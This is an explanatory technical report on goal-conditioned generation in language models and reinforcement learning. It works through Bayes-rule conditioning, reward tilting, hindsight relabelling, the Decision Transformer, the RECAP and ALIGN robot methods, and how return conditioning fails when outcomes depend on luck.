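# Goal-conditioned generation in language models and its relation to plug-and-play text control

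## What does it mean to condition a language model on a goal?

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write, it draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Goal-conditioned generation steers this process by giving the model a statement of the desired result along with the prompt, such as a topic, a score or a line of feedback. Plug-and-play control instead uses a separate component to shift the model's choices as it writes, leaving the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. Both methods are based on Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory.

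### Text generation as a series of actions

The probability of a whole text is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this factorisation as the basis of most modern language models. Here p(x) is the base model, the language model before any control is applied. The prompt is fixed throughout, so the notation omits it.

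Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, has its own terms for this process. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, treats the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the model's next-token distribution as the policy. Nothing random happens between actions, because the chosen token is just added to the end of the text.

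A reward is a number that measures how desirable an action or outcome is, and the return is the total reward collected over one attempt. A reward model is a model trained to score outputs, usually from human judgements. A language model's output is typically scored once, when the text is complete, so the return equals that score. We can treat each token as an action, or the entire completion as a single action. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the two approaches are equivalent as long as late rewards count as much as early ones. The examples below use whole completions because the arithmetic is easier.

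### Forms of goal signal

A goal signal is an input that states what result the output should have. It can take quite different forms:

- A label. The language model CTRL, as *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) describes it, learned to respond to codes placed in front of the input, each standing for an attribute of the text.
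- A score. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, sort training responses by quality into five equally full bins and give each bin its own symbol. Anyone who wants a good response supplies the symbol for the top bin.
- A threshold. The same paper also tries plain instructions, such as "Generate a response with a non-toxicity score greater than 0.85".
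- A set of weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) writes the trade-off between several aims into the prompt: "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".
- A sentence of feedback. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, put the hoped-for verdict ahead of the task, for instance that the code is correct, efficient and compact.
- A set of features. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, define a topic by a list of words. The list goes to the outside component, and the language model never receives it as input.

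### Bayes' rule and the two routes

Conditioning means sampling from the distribution of outputs given that a stated condition holds. Write g for the goal and p(g|x) for the probability that text x meets it. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution wanted:

p(x|g) = p(x) p(g|x) / p(g)

The denominator p(g) is the share of the base model's outputs that meet the goal. It is the same for every x, so authors usually drop it and write p(x|g) ∝ p(x) p(g|x), where ∝ means "proportional to". A text x scores well under this formula if the base model is fairly likely to write it and it is fairly likely to meet the goal.

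The formula also limits how much conditioning can raise a text's probability. Because p(g|x) cannot exceed 1, the increase is at most a factor of 1/p(g). If half of the base model's outputs meet the goal, conditioning can at most double a text's probability. A text that has zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after conditioning.

One way to get p(x|g) is to learn it in training. Developers collect texts along with the results those texts achieved, then train a model to predict the text from the result, so they don't have to calculate p(g|x). Luo and colleagues show that if the responses come from the base model and an evaluator gives feedback on each, the model that best fits the pairs has exactly the Bayes' rule distribution for every piece of feedback that can occur in the data. This approach requires a training run and often limits users to a fixed set of goals.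 Dathathri and colleagues say that CTRL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and more than 50 control codes, produces high-quality results, but that its developers had to choose the codes in advance.

The other approach leaves p(x) unchanged and supplies p(g|x) from outside the model during generation. Dathathri and colleagues paired GPT-2 medium, a 345-million-parameter model, with attribute classifiers, small models that estimate the probability that a text has a given property. Each classifier needed only about a thousand trainable parameters, and a word list needed none, so adding a new goal requires very little training. However, Luo and colleagues point out that the probability of good feedback exists only for a finished response, while the model must choose tokens one at a time. Any method that steers the model from outside must therefore predict from a partial text how the whole will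 turn out.

In theory, training a model on labelled text and attaching a classifier to a base model produce the same distribution, but only if both start from the same p(x). A model trained on labelled web pages learns what pages with that label look like on the web, including any stylistic patterns that happen to accompany the label there. If a classifier is attached to a different base model, the output reflects that model's stylistic patterns instead.

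### A worked example

Suppose a base model can continue a prompt in only three ways, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Readers would rate these continuations positive with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. The goal g is a positive rating.

Multiplying each base probability by the matching chance of a positive rating gives 0.10, 0.15 and 0.18. These add up to 0.43, which is p(g), the base model's overall chance of a positive rating. Dividing each product by 0.43 gives the conditioned distribution, which is about 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42.

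Out of 1,000 samples from the base model, 500 would be the first continuation, 300 the second and 200 the third. Readers would like about 100, 150 and 180 of these, respectively. Discarding the 570 or so that they did not like leaves about 430, which contain the three continuations in the proportions just calculated. Conditioning is therefore equivalent to sampling from the base model and keeping only the samples that meet the goal.

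Maximising the rating gives a different result from conditioning on it. The policy with the highest expected rating always picks the third continuation, because its probability of a positive rating is 0.9, compared with 0.5 and 0.2 for the others. It would do so even if the base model produced that continuation only once in a million tries, because the base probabilities don't affect the choice. Maximising gets a positive rating 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for conditioning and 43% for the base model.

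That shortfall can be much larger. Russo considers a choice between two levers that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, under a policy that pulls each half the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of pulling them to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better lever would give 0.505. Conditioning closes only 1% of the gap because a successful pull is almost equally likely to have come from either lever.

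Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximising reward is the wrong objective for a language model. If one text has the highest reward, the reward-maximising model writes only that text. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and that few people would want a model with a single output. They concede that in translation or summarisation a user may care only about the best answer, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most likely output is often poor anyway.

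When a reward only records pass or fail, such as whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, many outputs tie for the highest reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses a toy model with five outputs at probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which only the first three are valid. Conditioning on validity changes the probabilities of those three to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps their relative proportions. The resulting distribution has the maximum expected reward of 1, but so does a policy that always produces the first output. Maximising expected reward does not determine which of these to use, while conditioning specifies a single distribution without reducing the expected reward.

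### Reward tilting and KL divergence

Conditioning needs a probability of success, but many goals come as a score with no natural pass mark. The graded version of the same idea is reward tilting, which reweights the base model's outputs by the exponential of their reward r(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(r(x)/β)

The positive number β determines how much the reward affects q. When β is large, the exponential is close to 1 for every text, so q stays near the base model. When β is small, differences in reward outweigh differences in base probability.

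The formula is the answer to an optimisation problem, and stating that problem requires a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) )

The sum runs over all texts. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q favours texts that are unlikely under p. It is infinite if q gives positive probability to a text that has zero probability under p. It is not symmetric, so KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) generally differ. In the example with three continuations, the conditioned distribution has a divergence of 0.18 from the base model (using natural logarithms), while the policy that always picks the third continuation has a divergence of 1.61.

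Korbak and colleagues show that the tilted distribution is the distribution q that maximises expected reward minus β × KL(q‖p). They interpret this as Bayesian updating, where p(x) is the prior and exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence from the reward. Developers widely use the same penalised objective to train language models on human feedback, and Lambert describes β in that setting as controlling how far training can move the model from p to increase reward. Sampling from the tilted distribution can also steer a model without training it. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, Dang, Han and colleagues (2025) do this with a fixed model that fills in masked text over repeated passes.

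Ordinary conditioning is the special case where the reward is log p(g|x) and β is 1. The exponential then cancels the logarithm, leaving p(x) p(g|x). If the reward were p(g|x) itself, with β still 1, the three continuations would instead have probabilities of 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) states the same equivalence for models that generate by removing noise. Its β is the inverse of the one here, so larger values give the reward more influence, and a number used this way is called a guidance strength.

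With log p(g|x) as the reward, the example runs as follows for different values of β:

| β | First continuation | Second | Third | Chance of a positive rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 1 (conditioning) | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The lower rows correspond to requiring positive ratings from several independent readers. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares p(g|x), which is equivalent to requiring two positive ratings, and a β of 0.2 is equivalent to requiring five. Conditioning the model repeatedly, each time on a new positive rating, has the same effect, so enough repetitions lead to the same result as maximising.

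Pass/fail rewards behave differently when β is small. All valid outputs have the same reward, so changing β doesn't change their relative probabilities. Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the base model conditioned on success. At β = 0, the penalty vanishes, and all policies that produce only valid outputs are again equally good.

Conditioning and optimising are therefore easier to tell apart by their end points than by single training steps. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training on pass/fail rewards. Standard reinforcement learning raises the success rate, while fitting the model to its own successful outputs raises the logarithm of that rate. The two methods push the model in the same direction on any one prompt and differ only in how much weight they give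 each prompt. In both, the target changes as the model changes, whereas conditioning, as defined here, always refers to the original p(x).

How small β must be before a rare text overtakes a common one follows from a formula that Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive for two outputs a and b:

log( q(a)/q(b) ) = log( p(a)/p(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β

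The third continuation has a lower log probability than the first by log(0.5/0.2), about 0.92, and a higher reward by log(0.9/0.2), about 1.50. It becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below about 1.6, which is why the order changes between the second and third rows of the table. A text that starts out a million times less likely than another would need a reward about 13.8 × β higher to become equally likely. Li and Liu use the formula to explain why reward training can change a model's behaviour quite suddenly. In their account, little seems to change until β or the reward gap crosses the threshold, and then probability shifts quickly to outputs that were rare before.

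## How did reinforcement learning and robotics turn goals into inputs?

In early reinforcement learning, the designer fixed the goal in advance. In Q-learning, a standard method, a system learns a function Q(s, a), the return it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The goal affects this function only through the rewards and is not an input, so a robot trained to reach the door needs a new reward and new training before it can reach the window.

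Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) studied problems where the goal keeps changing. Her algorithm, DG-learning (for "distance to goal"), applied what it learned about one goal to others, and it outperformed Q-learning in a fairly large artificial world where actions had partly random effects. In *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling presented a companion algorithm that divides the world into regions, which makes learning faster but routes slightly longer. *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*, a section of a 1996 survey of the field, gives the practical motive, which is that a learning module in a larger system receives its goals from outside while it runs.

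In 2015, Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value function approximators, neural networks that take the goal as an input. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a setup in which every goal g has its own reward function. The system draws a goal at the start of each attempt and keeps it to the end. The network estimates the value of taking action a in state s for that goal, written Q(s, a, g) instead of the usual Q(s, a). One network can then serve all the goals, and what it learns about one goal also shifts its estimates for similar ones. A goal can be a complete description of the desired state or just one property of it, such as an object's horizontal position.

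### Hindsight relabelling

Adding the goal to the input doesn't solve the problem of rare rewards. If an agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches its goal and it never gets there, all its attempts score equally badly and it has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a string of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular string. At 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so random flipping will almost never produce the right one.

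Designers often get around this with a shaped reward, which gives partial credit for getting closer. But shaping takes expertise. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a brick-stacking system whose developers had to balance five fairly complicated reward terms.

Hindsight relabelling needs no partial credit. It treats the result an attempt actually reached as if it had been the goal, so that every attempt becomes a training example. Imagine a robot that has to push a box from 10 cm to 40 cm from the edge of a table, where anything within 2 cm counts as a success. After four pushes the box has got only as far as 31 cm:

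| Push | Position of the box afterwards | Reward if the goal is 40 cm | Reward if the goal is 31 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 23 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 28 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 31 cm | −1 | 0 |

The algorithm stores the attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with 31 cm as the goal. The two copies differ only in the goal input and the rewards. From the second copy, the network learns which pushes move a box to 31 cm. Because the goal is a number in the network's input, this also improves its estimates for 33 cm or 35 cm, and learning from later attempts that land there helps it reach 40 cm. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare the effect to a curriculum, since the relabelled goals get harder as the agent improves.

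The relabelled copy is accurate because the goal affects only the agent's choice of action. The push determines where the box slides, whatever the robot was aiming for. However, a robot aiming for 31 cm might have pushed differently, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out. The learning algorithm must therefore be off-policy, like Q-learning, so that it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen.

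The same paper, which traces relabelling back to Kaelbling, lists two assumptions behind the 2017 method. Each goal must have a pass/fail reward, and a known function must map any state to the goal it achieves. For the box, that function returns its position. No such simple function exists for a goal like "fold the shirt neatly", so a person or another model has to judge what the attempt achieved.

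On the bit-flipping task, standard deep Q-learning handled strings of up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it handled up to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated seven-joint arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. They found that relabelling was essential for learning these tasks from pass/fail rewards, and that it worked better with these than with shaped rewards. The policies then ran on a physical robot without further training. Because lifting was hard to learn, they started half of its training attempts from a recorded state with the box already in the gripper, though they later found a way to avoid this.

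### From value functions to imitation

These systems still tried to find the best action for each goal. In December 2019 several groups proposed a simpler method, which was to relabel each attempt with what it achieved and then train a network to predict the action from the situation and the label. Schmidhuber called his version upside-down reinforcement learning because the return, which other methods predict, becomes an input. A command might specify how much reward to collect and in how much time. Ghosh and colleagues used goal states as the labels in goal-conditioned supervised learning. Their agent makes attempts, relabels them with the states it reached, learns to imitate them and repeats the cycle. Kumar, Peng and Levine conditioned the policy on the return or on the advantage, which is how much better an action is expected to do than the policy's average action in the same situation.

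With enough data, this kind of training produces the Bayes' rule distribution from the previous section, applied to single actions. The network still sometimes takes weaker actions, whereas Q-learning on the same relabelled data is designed to always take the best one.

Imitation performs somewhat worse than Q-learning but is simpler and more stable to train. Q-learning trains its estimates partly on its own earlier estimates, so errors can compound. Imitation avoids this by training the model to predict the recorded action, which is the same kind of problem as predicting the next token of a text.

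### The Decision Transformer

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-style network, the kind behind most language models, on records of attempts at games and simulated robot tasks. This is offline reinforcement learning, where the system learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and can't make new ones during training.

Each record becomes a sequence of three repeating elements: return-to-go, state and action. The return-to-go is the reward still to be collected from the present step to the end. If an attempt earned rewards of 3, 5 and 2, its returns-to-go were 10, 7 and 2, and the sequence is:

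10, s₁, a₁, 7, s₂, a₂, 2, s₃, a₃

Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go instead of rewards because the model has to choose actions based on the desired future reward, which past rewards don't specify. Each kind of element has its own learned layer that converts it into a vector, and another vector marks the time step. The network takes the last K steps, or 3K elements, as input and processes each element using only that element and earlier ones.

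Training rewards the network solely for predicting actions. At each state it predicts the action that followed, given everything up to that point. When the actions come from a fixed list, such as joystick moves, the loss is the one used for language models:

L = −Σ log p(aₜ | returns-to-go and states up to t, actions before t)

For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded action. Chen and colleagues found no benefit in also predicting states or returns. Every training label is true by construction because it records the reward that followed in that attempt, so the method is a form of hindsight relabelling in which the goal is a score.

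At test time the user picks the first return-to-go, for example an expert player's score, or 1 for a task with a pass/fail reward. Suppose the target is 10. The model takes 10 and the starting state as input and produces an action. If that action earns a reward of 3, the next return-to-go is 10 − 3 = 7, and the model produces its next action from 7 and the new state. The subtraction matches the training data, where the return-to-go always falls by the reward just received. If the action earns nothing, the target stays at 10, with fewer steps left to reach it. The model isn't guaranteed to reach the target, and when luck affects the outcome, a high target can select for lucky actions instead of good ones.

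In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues showed how a model trained by imitation can outperform its training data. They trained the model on random walks through a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from a goal node. Few random walks take the shortest route, but the returns-to-go indicated which stretches were short. When given the highest possible return as a target at each node, the model produced shortest paths.

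The main tests compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), then one of the strongest offline methods, and with plain imitation, which had no return input. On four Atari games, the training data was 1% of a large archive of recorded play. A score of 100 matches a professional player, and 0 matches random play:

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
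| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The Breakout result varied widely across the three training runs, with a spread of 97.5, and on Qbert the return input did not help. The simulated robot tasks gave clearer results. On a scale where 100 is an expert's score, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over nine combinations of walking robot and dataset, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for plain imitation.

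Chen and colleagues then checked how much of this came from ignoring bad data by running plain imitation on only the best-scoring 10%, 25% or 40% of the records. With plentiful data, the best of these filtered versions often did as well as the Decision Transformer. On a dataset from a mediocre policy for a two-legged walker, for instance, imitating the top 10% scored 78.8, while the Decision Transformer scored 74.0. This fits the fact that conditioning on a goal is mathematically equivalent to keeping only the samples that meet it. The return input still has a practical advantage, because the right percentage to keep varies by task and finding it requires testing each version in the environment. It also lets one model learn from all the records, good and bad.

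A few months later, Emmons, Eysenbach, Kostrikov and Levine examined in *RvS* which parts of such methods matter. In every group of tasks they tried, an ordinary two-layer network that predicted the action from the current state and a goal or target return was competitive with much more complex methods, including the Decision Transformer. Performance depended more on the network's capacity, on measures against overfitting, and on whether the input was a goal or a return. Chen and colleagues had reported that a small network given only the current step did worse than a transformer, but they were testing their plain-imitation baseline on Atari, where a single step may not contain all the information a player needs. The gains therefore seem to come mainly from the goal input, with the transformer helping when earlier steps matter.

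### Goal images and instructions for robots

When a robot's goal is hard to write as a number or a coordinate, a picture can be used instead. The policy receives the current camera image and an image of the desired scene, such as a tidy table, and outputs a movement. Relabelling is easy because any later frame of a recording shows a state that the robot reached from the earlier ones. However, the user needs a picture of the result before it exists, and the picture includes details that may have nothing to do with the goal, such as the lighting or the position of a cup.

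Written instructions avoid both problems, but someone has to describe what each recording shows. According to *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have mostly used language relabelling to enlarge existing datasets. One system, SOAR, uses a vision-language model to propose tasks for a robot and judge whether it succeeded, then trains the robot by goal-conditioned imitation. The 2026 paper's method starts from a task the robot can't yet do. It relabels failed attempts with the tasks the robot completed instead and trains on those, so that the robot gets better at the original task.

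Robots that follow instructions now often run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is pretrained on images and text and takes camera views and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually train VLAs to imitate demonstrations by people who control the robot remotely. Physical Intelligence (2025), a robotics company, explains in a post about its model π\*0.6 that small errors can lead to larger ones under this approach. A slightly misplaced gripper, for example, leads to a situation that differs a little from the demonstrations, where a larger error becomes more likely. The company says imitation can easily get a robot to succeed half of the time but rarely every time. Recordings of the robot's own attempts would cover the situations that follow an error, but simply imitating them would teach it to repeat its mistakes.

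### RECAP and the advantage label

RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), the method behind π\*0.6, adds a second goal signal to the instruction. The instruction specifies the task, and the new signal specifies whether the next movement should be better than usual. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues introduced RECAP in *π\*0.6* in November 2025.

The method needs a judgement of every movement, but people judge each attempt only as a whole. To evaluate individual movements, it uses a separate model, the value function, which takes the same camera views and instruction as the robot's policy and predicts how the rest of the attempt will go. The reward is −1 for each step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large negative number for failing, so in an attempt that is going well the value is roughly minus the number of steps left. Amin and colleagues rescale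 these values to lie between −1 and 0 and have the model predict a distribution over 201 bins.

The change in value over a stretch of movement gives the advantage:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(situation N steps later) − V(situation now)

In the later stages of training, N is 50. Suppose the value function predicts 200 steps to completion, so V is −200 before rescaling. If it predicts 120 more steps after the next 50, the advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of expectation. If it predicts 170, the advantage is −20. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter at the wrong angle and later struggles to insert it. The Decision Transformer would give every step of that attempt a poor return-to-go. A good value function would predict a worse outcome at the bad grasp, making the label there negative.

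RECAP reduces the advantage to a yes-or-no label, and the policy's input contains either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" just before the movement. Amin and colleagues set the threshold for a positive label separately for each task. About 30% of the demonstration data gets the positive label in pretraining, and about 40% of the robot's own attempts get it later. For folding T-shirts, they lowered the share to 10% because the robot already succeeded most of the time and mainly needed to be faster.

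The threshold controls how far the policy moves from its data. If 40% of actions in a situation get the label, the 1/p(g) limit from the previous section means the label can make an action at most 2.5 times as likely. If 10% do, the maximum is 10 times. Training also drops the label at random 30% of the time, so the model learns to act with and without it. Classifier-free guidance can then combine the two predictions to strengthen the label's effect.

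Training proceeds as follows:

1. Amin and colleagues first train the value function and then the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and robots.
2. They fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, with every label set to positive.
3. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts an expert takes over when the robot goes wrong.
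4. They retrain the value function on all the data for that task, relabel the movements and retrain the policy. The expert's corrections always get the positive label.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 if necessary, each time starting from the pretrained models to prevent drift.

When the robot is in use, it always receives the positive label. It no longer needs the value function, so it runs as fast as before. In the conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) report that a round of fine-tuning uses an average of about 200 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

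The tests used a robot with two arms and three cameras. It had 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or a pair of shorts, 200 seconds to make a double espresso, 500 seconds for harder laundry and 600 seconds to assemble, label and stack a cardboard box. The robot trained on 11 kinds of item for the harder laundry, but the reported scores come from button-up shirts, which are among the most difficult. Amin and colleagues compared the final policy with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Throughput, the number of successes per hour, more than doubled for espresso and harder laundry, and the failure rate fell by about half. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the harder laundry.

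Physical Intelligence also reports that the espresso success rate more than doubled. This is hard to reconcile with a halving of failures, since a rise from below 50% to above 90% would cut failures at least fivefold. The longest espresso run lasted 13 hours according to the paper, but from 5:30am to 11:30pm according to the company's post. The robot also folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours and assembled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory.

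Further rounds of practice helped, though not always immediately. With T-shirts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised throughput by 50%. Box assembly got slower after the first round, then doubled its throughput in the second. In another experiment, the T-shirt was initially laid out in a way that often led the robot to fold the collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues credit this entirely to the robot's own attempts, although they write in the appendix to the first version of the paper that they also collected human corrections for that experiment.

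They also trained policies on the same T-shirt data with two other methods. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates good actions more strongly than bad ones, produced a fairly reliable but much slower robot. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, did not perform well either, and both methods struggled to improve on fine-tuning with demonstrations. The PPO result is weak evidence about the algorithm in general, because PPO normally learns from fresh attempts by the current policy and here it had to learn from stored ones. Conditioning suits robots because real attempts are slow to collect and labelled imitation can reuse all of them.

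RECAP still depends on people to judge attempts, reset the scene and step in when the robot goes wrong. It doesn't explore deliberately, so new techniques have to come from random variation or from a person. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate policy for each task and tested it in the setting where they had collected its data, so the reliability figures apply to specialized policies.

### How ALIGN changes the label

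Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, argue that the advantage label can lose information both when it is calculated and when it passes through the model. RECAP calculates the label by subtracting one predicted value from another and comparing the result with a threshold, so a small prediction error near the threshold flips the label. A label in the text prompt must then pass through the large vision-language network before it reaches the smaller network that generates movements, and by then its effect may be weak.

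ALIGN replaces the calculation with a classifier that compares two moments 50 frames apart and predicts "positive" or "negative" directly. To train it, Wang and colleagues sample pairs of frames from clean demonstrations and label a pair positive if the second frame comes more than 30 frames after the first. The classifier therefore learns to recognize forward progress without human labels. However, its output measures progress rather than true advantage, and it is never trained on examples marked as failures.

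The label then goes directly to the movement network, which refines random noise into a movement over several steps. One of the network's inputs marks how far the refinement has progressed. ALIGN adds the label to this input, and the combined input adjusts the network's activations at every layer.

Wang and colleagues tested these changes on stacking three bowls and hanging a key on a hook. For each task they had 100 clean demonstrations and 100 recordings full of mistakes and retries. Each policy had 30 trials:

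| Policy | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, clean demonstrations only | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Imitation, retries added | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style label in the prompt | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| ALIGN's label in the prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's label in the movement network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Adding the retries without labels made almost no difference, so the extra data helped only when labels marked which stretches were good and which were bad. Direct prediction mainly recovered useful movements that the RECAP-style calculation had marked as negative. On held-out bowl-stacking recordings, it identified 79.2% of the good frames, compared with 71.1% for the RECAP-style calculation, with almost the same precision.

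ALIGN did much better than the RECAP-style label, with 12 more successes out of 30 for bowls and 9 more for keys. Moving the label out of the prompt added 6 successes for bowls and 5 for keys, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that the two changes help independently. The comparison also covers only RECAP's way of labelling, because none of these policies learned from its own attempts on the robot.

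Another experiment suggests that ordinary instructions can also have a weak effect when given only through the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained one policy on three tasks, each with a written instruction. It never unscrewed a bottle cap or hung a key, and it stacked bowls in 26.7% of trials. When they kept the instructions and also fed the task's category into the movement network, the success rates rose to 73.3% for the bottle cap, 50% for the key and 80% for the bowls.

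## When does asking for a high score fail, and does the failure carry over to text?

A model trained on recorded attempts learns which actions tend to come before each result. If chance affects the results, some of the actions that came before high scores were only lucky, and a model asked for a high score can repeat them. Text generation removes one source of chance, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, but raters, users and tools can still introduce chance.

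### Lucky actions in the data

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a one-move game that has three actions. The first always scores 1. The second scores 1 or −6 with equal probability, so it averages −2.5. The third is a bigger gamble that averages about −5. In the recorded games, the player chose each action a third of the time.

Suppose the records cover 600 games. The safe action earned exactly 1 in all 200 of its games, the smaller gamble did so in about 100 of its 200, and the bigger gamble never did. A model that learns from these records and receives a target of 1 will therefore play safe two thirds of the time and take the smaller gamble otherwise. Its average return is:

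(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

Playing safe every time would earn a return of 1. The records with that return include all the smaller gambles that won and none that lost, so the smaller gamble looks as reliable there as the safe action. More data doesn't help, because a million games would have the same proportions.

Paster and colleagues prove that conditioning on a goal reliably reaches it only if the goal is independent of chance in the environment. This means that, given the attempt so far, learning that it eventually reached the goal must not change the odds of what the environment does next. The gamble fails this condition because it wins half of the time overall but every time among the records with a return of 1.

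Their remedy, ESPER, changes the label. It sorts attempts into groups in such a way that an attempt's group gives no information about how chance turned out, then labels each attempt with the average return of its group. In the gambling game, the groups can simply be the three actions, with labels of 1, −2.5 and about −5. A request for 1 then always produces the safe action. Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and the value-based method CQL on this game and two harder ones. The best possible average on each is 1:

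| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the training data came from a player who only stacked pieces in that column. The Decision Transformer's score on this game is uncertain, since the paper's text reports no more than 0.2 for return conditioning, close to the 0.24 that a simpler network scored. In 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, return conditioning did no better with 5 million frames of data than with 5% of them. ESPER's drawbacks are that it has to learn to predict the environment and that its training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

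Reward tilting has the same weakness when it reweights whole attempts, including the environment's part in them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the value that exact tilting assigns to an action with an uncertain outcome. In this report's notation, it is β log E[exp(r/β)], where E is the average over outcomes. With β = 1, the smaller gamble is worth log(0.5e¹ + 0.5e⁻⁶), or about 0.31, although it loses 2.5 on average. The exponential gives the good outcome nearly all the weight, as if the player could influence the coin. The usual correction holds the environment's odds fixed and optimises only the policy, which restores the ordinary average.

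Conditioning on advantage can also help. *ACT* (2023) uses a small grid world with a cliff, where the Decision Transformer keeps taking a risky route to the goal because the highest recorded return came from that route. Replacing returns with advantages gave no usable policy at first, because the advantages were calculated for the random policy that had collected the data. The method needed advantages measured against a policy that had already improved. RECAP's labels for robots remove only part of the luck, since they still include luck from the next 50 steps.

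### When return conditioning finds the best policy

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues set out conditions under which a request for a given return succeeds:

- The environment is nearly deterministic. Each action has a usual reward and a usual next state, and departs from them with probability at most ε.
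- The data covers the target. From every starting situation, the recorded policy achieves exactly the target return with probability at least α.
- The target falls by each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

With unlimited data and a perfectly fitted model, the average return then falls short of the average target by at most:

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

H is the number of steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. If ε is zero, the shortfall is zero, and if the target is also the best return achievable from each starting situation, the policy is optimal. With 10 steps, a 0.1% chance of a surprise at each step and a target that 5% of attempts reach, the shortfall can be at most 2.2 out of 10. This is a worst case, but it shows how a rare target magnifies the effect of a little randomness.

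Two one-step examples from the same paper, with ε set to 0.01 here, show what can go wrong. In the first, one action always gives a reward of 0.99, and the other gives 1 with a 1% chance and otherwise 0. A recorded policy that picks each action half the time averages 0.5. Only the second action ever gives 1, so requesting 1 selects it every time and lowers the average to 0.01, whereas requesting 0.99 would select the first action every time.

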